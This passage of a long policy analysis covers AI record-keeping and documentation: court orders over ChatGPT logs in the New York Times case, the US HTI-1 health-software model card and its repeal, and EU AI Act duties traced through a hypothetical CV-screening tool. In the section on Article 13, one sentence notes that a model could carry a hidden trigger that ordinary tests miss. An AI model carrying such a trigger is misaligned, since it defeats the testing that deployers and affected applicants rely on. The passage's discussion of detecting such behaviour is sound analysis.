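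OpenAI objected that the order overrode the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of people without evidence to justify it. Judge Wang replied at a hearing that the order was temporary and that nobody would make the data public (Bloomberg Tax, *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case*, 2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. He thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete their chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data*, 2025).

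That inference is partly reasonable, because the most useful evidence may be what somebody wanted to delete. But people also delete chats about illnesses, debts and marriages, and the order required OpenAI to keep all of them, even though probably far fewer might matter to the case.

The two sides agreed to end the order in the autumn. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty to keep new chats as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving the chats of accounts linked to about 90 websites that the plaintiffs had listed, most of them news sites. OpenAI reported that only a small legal and security team could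 open the stored data.

### The orders to hand over chats

By then the dispute had moved from whether OpenAI had to keep chats to whether it had to hand them over. On 7 November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI had offered a search for relevant chats instead. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* quotes the company's argument that its users had "no stake in this case and no opportunity to defend their information from disclosure".

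User privacy was OpenAI's best argument, because nobody in the courtroom represented the users. But the company also had an interest in keeping the plaintiffs away from the evidence. A search for relevant chats would have exposed fewer people, though the plaintiffs would have had to trust the search. A sample can also show how often something happens, because it includes chats in which it did not happen.

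Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Judge Wang refused in December to reconsider her orders, and Judge Stein upheld them in early January 2026. The National Law Review lists the safeguards Judge Wang considered sufficient: a sample of 20 million from tens of billions of logs, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the parties may use the material. Those 20 million conversations were at most about one in a thousand of the logs.

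Removing identifying details was difficult. On 15 January Judge Wang called OpenAI's redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them and remove less, as Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*. If a company removes too little, a reader may recognise someone from her job, her town and her illness, but removing too much makes the chat useless as evidence. The benefits office would face a worse version of this problem, because the son's eighteenth birthday identifies the woman's household and also explains the answer she received.

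In March Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs date from before OpenAI added a filter that stops ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. Later logs could show what users received from the filtered product, but they might not show what the model would have written without the filter. The lawyers therefore had to know how OpenAI had set up the product, even though the case was about how it trained its models.

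On 9 July, the plaintiffs asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They allege that the company misrepresented for two years how well it could search its training data and logs (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). In their filing, they also allege that OpenAI already had searchable stores of de-identified chats when it persuaded them to accept the smaller sample (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI accused them of trying to "rewrite history" and pointed to the millions of dollars it had spent on producing evidence (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*).

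The copyright claims, the main issue in the case, are still undecided. On 2 November, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the publishers were waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could settle the claims without a trial. The request for sanctions also seems to be undecided. OpenAI's running account of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, covers events up to the end of October 2026 and mentions no ruling on the request, although OpenAI might not report a ruling against it.

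### How long a benefits office should keep its chats

The orders are sometimes a reason for organisations to log as little as possible. A business with a Zero Data Retention agreement had nothing at OpenAI for the court to preserve, which is the most reliable protection. But Air Canada lost partly because it produced so little evidence, and an organisation without records has to rely on whatever the other side kept.

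The office can't rely on the supplier's logs in place of its own. The woman with the rent supplement asked for the reason after two months, and OpenAI's ordinary API logs would have expired after 30 days. Even if the logs still existed, the office would have had to persuade the supplier to find her chat among all its other customers' chats.

Most of the conflict concerns the questions, answers and personal files, which are the sensitive part of the record. The model version, system prompt, settings, approvals and public leaflets contain little or nothing about claimants, so the office can keep them for years. It could delete the sensitive part once the time for challenging a decision has passed, unless a law such as the EU AI Act requires it to keep some logs for longer. It would have to suspend deletion for any chat that becomes the subject of a complaint or lawsuit.

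While the office holds the text, it can limit who reads it. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping as little personal material as possible in a trail and recording access to the logs. They also warn against using logs to watch staff. The office will be tempted to do so, because comparing drafts with signed letters would also show how fast each caseworker works.

The office could also offer every claimant a copy of the chat when it ends, with a reference number for finding the rest of the record. This would cost very little, and the claimant could keep the copy for as long as she liked. The woman could have used it to prove what the office had told her, as Moffatt used the screenshot, though it would not explain why the chat window gave a wrong answer.

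## US health-record rules: a model card required by law

The benefits office has to bargain with its supplier for information about the model, and a small office may get very little. American hospitals have had the help of a federal rule, HTI-1. Since January 2025, it has required developers of certified health-record software to supply a kind of model card with the predictive tools they include, such as an alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). A second rule, HTI-5, abolishes this requirement from 28 December 2026.

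Both rules come from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services. ONC runs a voluntary certification programme for health-record software, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so most developers have little choice but to join. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

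### Who fills in the card and who reads it

The duty falls on the company that sells the record software. ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that the duty applies to any predictive tool the company supplies as part of a certified product, even if another firm built it. A hospital that trains its own model, or buys one separately, receives no card under the rule.

HTI-1 calls the entries on the card "source attributes". The rule, as set out in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), requires the software to let "a limited set of identified users" read them in plain language. Those users must also be able to change the entries and add new ones, which customers cannot do with an ordinary model card.

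A predictive tool has 31 attributes, in nine groups.

| Group | Attributes | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who built the tool, who paid for it, what it produces and what type of output that is |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users, and whether the tool informs a clinician's decision or replaces it |
| Cautions | 2 | Uses to avoid, known risks and limits |
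| Development data | 4 | Who was in the training data, which personal characteristics the model uses, how well the data fit the intended setting |
| Fairness | 2 | How the developer tried to make the output fair and reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Where else somebody tested the tool, who did it, on which patients and how |
| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness on the developer's own data and on outside data, and any studies of patients' outcomes |
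| Monitoring | 4 | How and how often somebody checks validity and fairness, and the results on local data |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects its performance |

Ten of the attributes describe the product and its proper use, six cover the model's data and fairness, nine cover its validation, and six cover its upkeep. For some of them, including external validation and results on local data, the software may show only that no information is available. A hospital could therefore receive a card that satisfies the rule but contains no evidence from any hospital except the one that supplied the training data.

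The rule also sets no minimum standard that a tool must meet. National Law Review notes that the rule leaves users to judge whether a tool is fair, valid and safe. A sepsis alert that missed half of all cases could stay in a certified product as long as the developer reported this.

### Drafted replies and visit notes

ONC wrote HTI-1 mainly with risk scores in mind, but the rule defines a predictive tool more broadly, as one that learns relationships from training data and supports decision-making with an output such as a prediction, classification or recommendation. A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, concludes that large language models will probably qualify when a certified developer supplies them and clinicians use them to support decisions.

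Suppose a patient writes to her doctor that her ankles have swollen since she started a new blood-pressure tablet, and asks whether she should stop taking it. The record software drafts a reply for the doctor to check. The draft advises her to keep taking the tablet and to book an appointment this week. This advice is a recommendation about treatment, so on a plain reading of the definition, the tool needs a model card.

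Software that turns a recorded visit into a written note is harder to classify. It supports a decision if it suggests a diagnosis, but if it only summarises the conversation, the developer could argue that it does clerical work, even though the next doctor will rely on the note when prescribing. Whether such a tool has a card may therefore depend on how its developer describes its purpose.

The attributes also suit generative tools less well than risk scores. A hospital can compare a sepsis score with what later happened to the patient, and the developer can report the result as a single number. There are many acceptable ways to answer the woman with the swollen ankles, so a developer would first have to decide what counts as a valid reply. A health-record company that licenses a general-purpose model may not know enough about its training data to fill in the fields about the people represented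 in it.

### What the hospital adds for itself

If the hospital found the drafted replies too long, it might add an instruction to keep them under 80 words. The shorter drafts might then leave out the advice to seek urgent help for breathlessness. The developer's card would still be accurate, because none of the 31 attributes covers the hospital's own prompt. The attributes also don't cover which parts of a patient's record the tool retrieves, or how often doctors send a draft unchanged.

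The card has a field for local validity, where results on local data can go. Most model cards lack one, but someone still has to produce the results. The hospital might ask two doctors to grade 200 drafts, half written before the new instruction and half after, and record the outcome in that field. A developer that sells the same tool to hundreds of hospitals is unlikely to do this for each of them.

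For visit notes, the most useful fact may be whether the hospital keeps the recording, but no attribute covers the recording. Suppose a note gives a dose of 50 milligrams when the patient was taking 15. Anyone with the recording can hear whether the doctor misspoke. Without it, nobody can tell whether she said the wrong number, the software misheard "fifteen", or the model changed the figure when it wrote the summary.

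The hospital could have added one, along with the current text of its prompt, because HTI-1 requires the software to accept extra attributes. The same form could then have described the deployment as well as the model, though the rule did not require this.

### ONC's reasons for removing the card

In December 2025, less than a year after the duty began, ONC proposed HTI-5. The proposal would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven, according to ONC's fact sheet, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. One of the revisions would "fully remove" what ONC called the AI model card requirements.

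ONC argued that there was no public evidence that the cards had improved patient care, Healthcare Dive reported at the time. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* adds a political reason, the White House's policy of deregulating AI. By the time of the final rule, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC was also arguing that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, and for a federal rule against discrimination.

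The estimated savings from HTI-5 are large, but they are of little use for judging the burden of model cards. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2025) estimated that the proposal would save developers more than 1.4 million hours in its first year, or about 4,000 hours per developer. The final rule removes fewer criteria, and *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) puts its savings at $108.1 million a year, worth $1.55 billion today if they continue indefinitely. Both estimates cover every change in the rule, and many of the changes concern old technology unrelated to AI.

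ONC also said that the requirements affected a relatively limited group of developers, according to the investor newsletter *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026). If so, fewer hospitals benefited from the cards than the reach of certified software suggests. Fewer companies had to pay for the cards too, so abolishing the requirements probably accounts for a modest part of the savings.

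### The objections and the final rule

A large majority of those who commented on the cards wanted to keep them, according to Nonalgorithmic. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) opposed their removal and compared them to nutrition labels. The National Rural Health Association (NRHA) said that it had supported HTI-1 partly because the rule made algorithms more transparent, and that rural hospitals had already spent heavily to comply. The American Hospital Association supported removing duplicate criteria but disagreed with ONC in several areas, including the changes to decision support, according to TechTarget.

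Some commenters questioned ONC's assumption about who would read this information. A doctor on a night shift has no time to study how a developer validated a sepsis alert. The people who need this information are the hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams, who decide whether to switch the alert on and later compare its performance with what the developer promised.

The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) suggested improving the cards instead. Developers would publish the attributes in a versioned, machine-readable form so that hospitals, insurers and accreditors could check them continuously. This would have helped them notice when a developer retrains a model a year after purchase, which a committee that reads the card only once, before buying, will miss. The proposal would not have revealed the hospital's own 80-word limit unless the hospital published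 its settings in the same way.

ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* confirms that it appeared in the Federal Register two days later and takes effect on 28 December. The rule removes 14 criteria instead of 34. It still removes the model-card requirement, along with the developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the developers, welcomed several of ONC's adjustments without singling out the cards.

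ONC had planned to drop all 13 privacy and security criteria but kept them after most commenters objected. According to Gayed, providers argued that without the criteria they would have to verify the protections themselves, and that small and rural providers have the least power to demand them in a contract.

Much the same argument applies to model cards. A rural hospital can't easily find out which patients were in a model's training data, and it has no more bargaining power over this than over encryption. Gayed defends the distinction by arguing that security is hard for buyers to verify, whereas how a company explains its AI is a design choice that the market can settle. That is persuasive for the layout of a screen, but much less so for the results of an external validation, which a buyer must either get from the developer or reproduce at great expense.

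### What hospitals can still ask for

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every update. A large hospital group could probably insist on this. Without such terms, existing cards will go out of date because developers no longer have to revise them. A hospital could then have a card for an earlier version of a tool whose name has stayed the same, as happened with GPT-4o.

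The main voluntary alternative is the model card from the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit organisation whose members include hospitals and technology companies. It includes much of the information that HTI-1 requires, such as intended use, known risks, development data, funding and test results. It also has a field for any foundation model inside the product. This field is useful for the tool that drafts replies, because a hospital that knows which company's model it is using can look up that company's documents.

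The coalition's card is voluntary for developers, so its value depends on customers who refuse to buy products without one. The coalition's size is poor evidence of uptake, because an organisation can join without publishing a card. The number of products hospitals buy with a completed card would be much better evidence.

Hospitals can also keep their own records, and a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide in advance whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments shows how informative these can be. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. Even an excellent model card written before launch could not have contained that figure, which is known only because someone recorded both the AI's answers and the clinicians'.

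### Whether the card failed

The evidence is too weak to show that the card failed. ONC's best argument is that clinicians rarely opened it, but the number of views is a poor measure of a document meant for a committee. If five people read the card for a sepsis alert before the hospital buys it, and nobody opens it again, the software will record only five views, even though the alert may affect thousands of patients. The rule required access only for a limited set of users, so ONC seems to have judged the card by readers for whom it was never essential.

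The lack of evidence that patients benefited is also weak support for removal, because the cards had been required for less than a year when ONC proposed to abolish them. A better card might lead a hospital to reject a bad tool, but the faulty alerts this prevented would be hard to find in any data on patient care.

The card's supporters have not proved their case either. It is plausible that governance teams are its real readers, and *ONC HTI-1*, a guide for such teams at academic hospitals, describes HTI-1 as the federal rule they encounter most often in clinical work. But a team can encounter a rule often without learning much from the documents it requires. ONC could have asked a sample of hospitals how many tools they had rejected, restricted or tested further because of something on a card. If the answer had been close to none after two or three years, there would have been a good case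 for abolishing the card.

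## The EU AI Act: separate documents for models and for systems

A health-record company that licensed a language model might not have known enough about the model's training to fill in the American card. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that applies across industries, partly addresses this problem by dividing the documentation work. The model's developer documents the model and shares some of that information with the company that builds a product around it, and that company documents the product. The Act also places duties on the organisation that uses the product and gives some affected people a right to an explanation. The duties for high-stakes products start only in December 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how well this works.

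### A model, a system and a hiring tool

A general-purpose AI model shows significant generality and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", according to the definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A language model usually fits this definition. It becomes an AI system only when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a developer that builds its model into its own product and offers that product to others has usually placed the model on the market too, so it still has to document the model.

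An AI system in this sense is the product as its provider sells it. A configured deployment also includes the settings, data and staff that the buyer adds. The Act covers those additions mainly through duties on the buyer, whom it calls the deployer.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, which researchers in Pisa wrote with staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, applies the Act to a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool works in five steps:

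1. It extracts facts from each CV and from the job description.
2. It converts them into lists of numbers that a program can compare.
3. It scores how well each applicant matches the job.
4. It ranks the applicants and produces a shortlist.
5. A recruiter makes the decision.

A language model can do the first three steps in response to a single prompt.

Suppose that in 2028 a software company launches such a tool, using a language model that another company hosts, and sells it to a hotel chain. The chain advertises for a night manager and receives 600 applications. The tool scores each one from 0 to 100, and the recruiter reads the 30 with the highest scores. A woman who has run a hotel at night for six years scores 41 and gets a rejection. Her CV has two columns, and the tool failed to read the right-hand column, which listed that job.

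The Act treats tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Most of the duties below therefore apply to them, in addition to those that apply to the model.

| Provision | Object | Who writes or keeps it | Main reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53, Annex XI: technical documentation | Model | Model's developer | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
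| Article 53, Annex XII: information for builders | Model | Model's developer | Tool's provider |
| Article 53: summary of training content | Model | Model's developer | The public |
| Article 11, Annex IV: technical documentation | System | Tool's provider | Authorities |
| Articles 12, 19 and 26: logs | System in use | The tool's provider and the employer each keep the logs they control | Provider, employer, authorities |
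| Article 13: instructions for use | System | Tool's provider | Employer |
| Article 14: human oversight | System in use | The provider designs the measures and the employer appoints the people | Recruiter |
| Article 86: explanation | One decision | Employer | Rejected applicant |

### What the model's developer hands over

The developer has to describe the same model twice. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 53* requires technical documentation for the authorities, covering how the developer trained and tested the model and the evaluation results. Annex XI adds the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the data, and the computing power and energy used in training. The AI Office and national authorities can request all this, but the company that makes the hiring tool cannot.

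That company gets the shorter description in Annex XII. It covers the tasks the model is meant for, the developer's acceptable use policy, the architecture, the type and origin of the training data, and what a builder needs to integrate the model. It also gives the maximum input length, which is useful here because a model might cut off a long CV.

Annex XII is almost a subset of Annex XI. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* calls it a strict subset, but the input limit appears only in Annex XII. Under Annex XII, the tool's provider does not learn why the developer designed the model as it did and is not entitled to the test results. Article 53 does require the developer to provide enough information for "a good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations. The same sentence protects the developer's trade secrets, so the two companies could easily disagree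 about how much is enough.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models puts both descriptions on one Model Documentation Form and marks which entries are for authorities and which are for builders. Signing the Code gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies, but it helps the hiring tool's provider much less, because the form largely repeats the two annexes.

Developers of open-source models do not have to provide either description if they publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. This exemption does not cover the most advanced models, which the Act regards as posing systemic risk. The tool's provider may therefore have to choose between a hosted model that has the documents but whose internals it cannot access, and an open model that it can examine but that lacks the documents.

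If a model developer withholds information it must share, the provider of a tool built on its model can complain to the European Commission. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) offers confidential treatment but does not accept anonymous complaints. A small software company may hesitate to report the supplier its only product depends on.

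### What the tool's provider must add

The tool's provider is responsible for the whole product, including the model it did not build. Its technical file under Annex IV must explain the tool's purpose, how its parts fit together, its logic and the main design choices. The file must also contain signed and dated test reports and a plan for monitoring the tool after sale. The hiring tool's file should include the prompt used to request a score and the program that reads CVs.

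*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* breaks Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 requirements and 488 guiding questions. It suggests evidence for some of the answers and shows how much more evidence a provider could offer with an open model.

| Question, shortened | Evidence with any model | Further evidence with an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Which features of a candidate do you assume predict performance in the job? | Prompt templates, tests that remove parts of a CV | Analysis of which features matter most |
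| How does the tool calculate its score, and can you see the whole calculation? | The developer's model card, reasons for the chosen measures | The scoring algorithm |
| What helps a recruiter interpret a score? | Explanations derived from the tool's outputs | Methods applied to the model's internal representations |
| Could a fault in somebody else's system cause errors in yours? | Version control, a fallback, alerts for unusual scores | Internal tests that detect a decline after the model changes |

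The tests on CVs are probably the most informative evidence in the table. The provider could take 200 one-column CVs, reformat them in two columns and compare the scores. The content is identical, so the scores should be too. If the two-column versions scored 20 points lower on average, the provider would have found the fault that kept the woman from getting an interview, without needing the model's weights.

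Such a finding would belong in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires these to cover the tool's accuracy, any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy and, where appropriate, specifications for the input data. With this information, the hotel chain could have asked applicants for one-column CVs.

For the uses listed in Annex III, the provider assesses its own compliance, and an outside body has a role only for biometric systems. The provider must keep the technical file for ten years, but people outside the company might never read it unless an authority asks for it.

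### What the employer must keep

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must serve purposes such as identifying risks and monitoring the system, but the article lists specific contents only for certain biometric systems. It does not clearly require a hiring tool to save the text it extracted from a CV, the prompt or the model's dated version. If the log contained only the time, an applicant number and the score of 41, nobody could use it to explain the score. The extracted text would show that the woman's last job was missing. The chain should therefore insist on a fuller record, like the one the benefits office kept for the man who asked about his earnings.

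The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the tool's purpose, and for at least six months, unless another law, such as a data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19 requires the tool's provider to do the same for logs on its own servers. The developer of the hosted model has neither duty, because it did not supply the hiring tool.

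Six months can be too short a time to keep logs. Suppose the chain rejects the woman on 1 March and deletes its logs on 1 September, and a lawyer takes up her case in October. The lawyer could ask an authority for help, and the authority can still obtain the ten-year file on how the tool works in general, but the record of what the tool did with her CV would be gone.

The employer also has to tell applicants that it uses the tool, and assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the tool so that those people can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.

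The hotel chain's recruiter could override any score on her screen, but she only looks at the 30 highest, so she never sees the woman's application. If the recruiter also read 30 random applications from the other 570, she might notice that some good candidates had scored badly and that their CVs had two columns. The Act requires oversight but does not specify this kind of check, so the provider would have to recommend it or the chain would have to think of it.

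### What a rejected applicant may ask for

The European Commission's *Article 86* lets a person ask the deployer of a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. A job applicant who suspects discrimination should easily meet these conditions.

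A useful reply would tell the woman that the tool had scored her CV against the job description, that the recruiter had read only the 30 highest-scoring applications, and that the tool had found no night management experience in her CV. She would see the mistake immediately. The chain might instead reply that its system assesses skills and experience and that a recruiter makes every final decision. This is accurate, but it gives her nothing to dispute. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, and the second reply would not do this.

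Article 86 does not entitle her to the logs, the technical file or the model's weights. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives her a separate right to the personal data the chain holds about her. That would include the text extracted from her CV if the chain had kept it.

Article 86 will probably have a limited effect, according to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society. The article covers only high-risk systems, and the GDPR's existing right to an explanation takes precedence where both apply. But the GDPR right mainly concerns fully automated decisions. Article 86 could therefore help most where a recruiter makes the formal decision after a tool has sorted the applicants, which is how many employers would use a shortlist.

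The woman with the rent supplement would gain little from it even if her benefits office were in the EU. The chat window misinformed her, but she dropped the claim herself, so the office made no decision. A chat window that answers general questions would also probably not count as high-risk, though a system that assessed her eligibility would.

### Where the chain can break

A provider can test a hosted model from outside, but only the developer can answer some questions about it. If the hiring tool scored graduates of certain universities too highly, the provider could measure the effect by changing the university on otherwise identical CVs. But it could not tell whether the training data or later training caused the effect, or whether the developer already knew about it.

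To close this gap, Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, includes suppliers of AI models in this duty and allows fines for breaches of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

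The fines give a supplier a reason to sign a contract, but a small software company will still have little influence over the terms. The AI Office can recommend standard terms for these contracts, but *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* reports that it had not yet published any. The EU has model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, which a private company could adapt.

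Even if the provider has done everything right, the developer may retrain the hosted model without renaming it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and the signed test reports then no longer describe the tool that employers are using. A contract could require the developer to notify the provider of each new version, so that the provider could repeat its tests on the 200 CVs before switching.

The worst break in documentation occurs when there is no dedicated hiring tool. A recruiter might paste the 600 applications into a general chatbot and ask for the best 30. By using a general product for a high-risk purpose, the hotel chain would become the provider of a high-risk system and have to produce the technical file, instructions and logs itself. The company behind the chatbot would normally have to help, for instance by disclosing known weaknesses and giving access for tests. But the amended Article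 25 releases it from this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A line in the terms of use might be enough, and the hotel chain would then have to document a system it cannot examine, with nobody obliged to help.

### Whether Article 13 requires a view inside the model

Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". People disagree about whether a provider can meet this requirement without showing how the model reached its output.

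The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, links several parts of Article 13 to explainability techniques such as SHAP. On this reading, a provider that cannot explain its model's scores would struggle to comply. The article's text gives this reading some support, since it requires the instructions to describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

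However, that requirement applies only "where applicable", so a provider could argue that its tool has no such ability and there is nothing to describe. Article 13 also bases its transparency standard on what deployers need to interpret the output and meet their own duties, and does not mention weights or internal mechanisms. The version the European Parliament voted for in June 2023 would have let users reasonably understand how the system functions, but the final text refers to interpreting its output.

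The narrower reading is therefore better, though the provider must still do a lot to satisfy it. A score of 41 alone would not be enough, because the recruiter could not tell whether it reflected weak experience or a misread CV. The tool could show the extracted CV beside the original and list the requirements it marked as unmet, which would help her more than a chart of the model's internal representations.

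The model's own explanation of the woman's score would have been less helpful. The model might have generated the explanation that she had no experience of night work. That could have been faithful to how it produced the score, since it never received the part of her CV that listed this experience, but it would still have misled the recruiter about her.

In some cases, looking inside the model may still be the best way for a provider to meet the duty. If the model marked down certain applicants only in rare circumstances, tests on a few hundred CVs could miss it, as ordinary safety tests can miss a hidden trigger. A provider with an open model could look for signs of this in the model's internal activity. Article 13 leaves the choice of method to the provider, and courts will have few chances to interpret the article before the duty starts.

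### What applies now and what the EU postponed

The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the hiring duties would have started. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
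| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, and transparency rules for certain AI systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including hiring (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (previously 2 August 2027) |
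| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

In December 2026, the provider of a hiring tool can already demand the Annex XII information about a recent model. But the Act doesn't yet require the provider to write its own technical file or its customers to keep logs.

The rejected applicant's position is less clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* shows that the EU postponed only three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems are in one of the postponed sections. An employer could argue that no hiring tool is legally high-risk until December 2027. Even an employer that wanted to explain its decision might not have the logs to do so.

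A high-risk system that reaches the market before the duties start remains exempt until its design changes significantly. According to the Omnibus, the exemption also covers later sales of the same type and model. If the software company had launched its tool in November 2027, it could have sold the tool to the hotel chain in 2028 without writing the file or the instructions.

It therefore matters what counts as a significant change. The provider might leave its own software alone for years while the developer replaces the hosted model several times. The Omnibus does not directly address this case. If a new model doesn't count, a tool could keep its exemption even after the part that scores applicants has changed completely. Regulators would therefore have good reason to treat most such replacements as significant.

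### Whether the duties produce more than paperwork

Companies complain that the Act creates too much paperwork, and the EU has partly agreed. One reason it gave for the Omnibus was that delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national bodies had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones, will be able to use a simplified form for their technical file.

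Answering the 488 guiding questions at half an hour each would take one person about 244 hours, or six working weeks, and the tests would take longer. That seems reasonable for a tool that sorts hundreds of thousands of applicants, but it is a lot of work for a small firm with three hotels as customers.

A more serious complaint is that a company can do all this work and still have no evidence that anyone can oversee the tool. Some of the questions allow this because they can be answered without testing the tool. A provider can answer "Has a risk management system been established?" with a yes and a link to a policy, but it has to run tests to say which features affect the score. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* leaves studies with real users for later, so nobody yet knows which of its questions lead companies to find faults.

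Employers can fall into the same habit. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It would prefer them to name a reviewer, list the events that should make that person intervene, and record what happened when the system behaved abnormally. It also finds that most mid-sized companies have a record-keeping policy but often can't prove that it covers a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

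An inspector could check this in an afternoon by picking ten rejected applicants at random and asking the hotel chain to explain each result from its records. If one of them had a two-column CV and the chain had kept the extracted text, the inspector could easily see the missing job. If the chain could produce only its policies and the provider's technical file, the inspector would know that it could not explain its rejections, however complete those documents were.

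## Verification Coverage: a proposal to approve deployments instead of models

The hotel chain has already rejected hundreds of people by the time an inspector asks it to explain ten rejections. The EU AI Act lets the hiring tool's provider assess its own compliance, and nobody has to approve the chain's use of the tool before it starts. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) proposes that institutions should approve each deployment separately. The decision would depend on whether people can check, monitor, answer for, challenge and withdraw the system, not on whether anyone can explain the model's internals.

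### The principle and the fallacy

Konrad and colleagues accept what they call the open-box principle, that knowing how a model works internally is useful evidence about whether to use it. Such knowledge can reveal failures that benchmarks miss, or show that a model relies on an accidental pattern. The open-box fallacy is to make this evidence the deciding condition, so that nobody may use a system in medicine or lending until someone can explain how it works internally.

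They argue that this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient. People can sometimes check an opaque model's output directly, as the reviewers of Consult did when they compared each answer with its themes. A hospital could understand a model completely but still use it on the wrong patients, without tracking the results or letting anyone object.

It is less clear who commits the fallacy. Konrad and colleagues write that people often treat AI in sensitive fields as unsafe to authorise until someone can explain its internals, but the laws in the previous two sections do not require such an explanation. HTI-1 required documents, and the EU AI Act relies on duties such as logging and human oversight, as Konrad and colleagues point out. Their account of what should decide approval is therefore more useful than their criticism of requiring explanations.

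The argument has two premises. First, a model's ability varies between similar tasks, so approval has to cover a particular use. Second, societies have long licensed human experts without seeing how their minds work.

### Consultants with and without GPT-4

The main evidence for the first premise is an experiment by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They gave realistic assignments to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short course on writing prompts.

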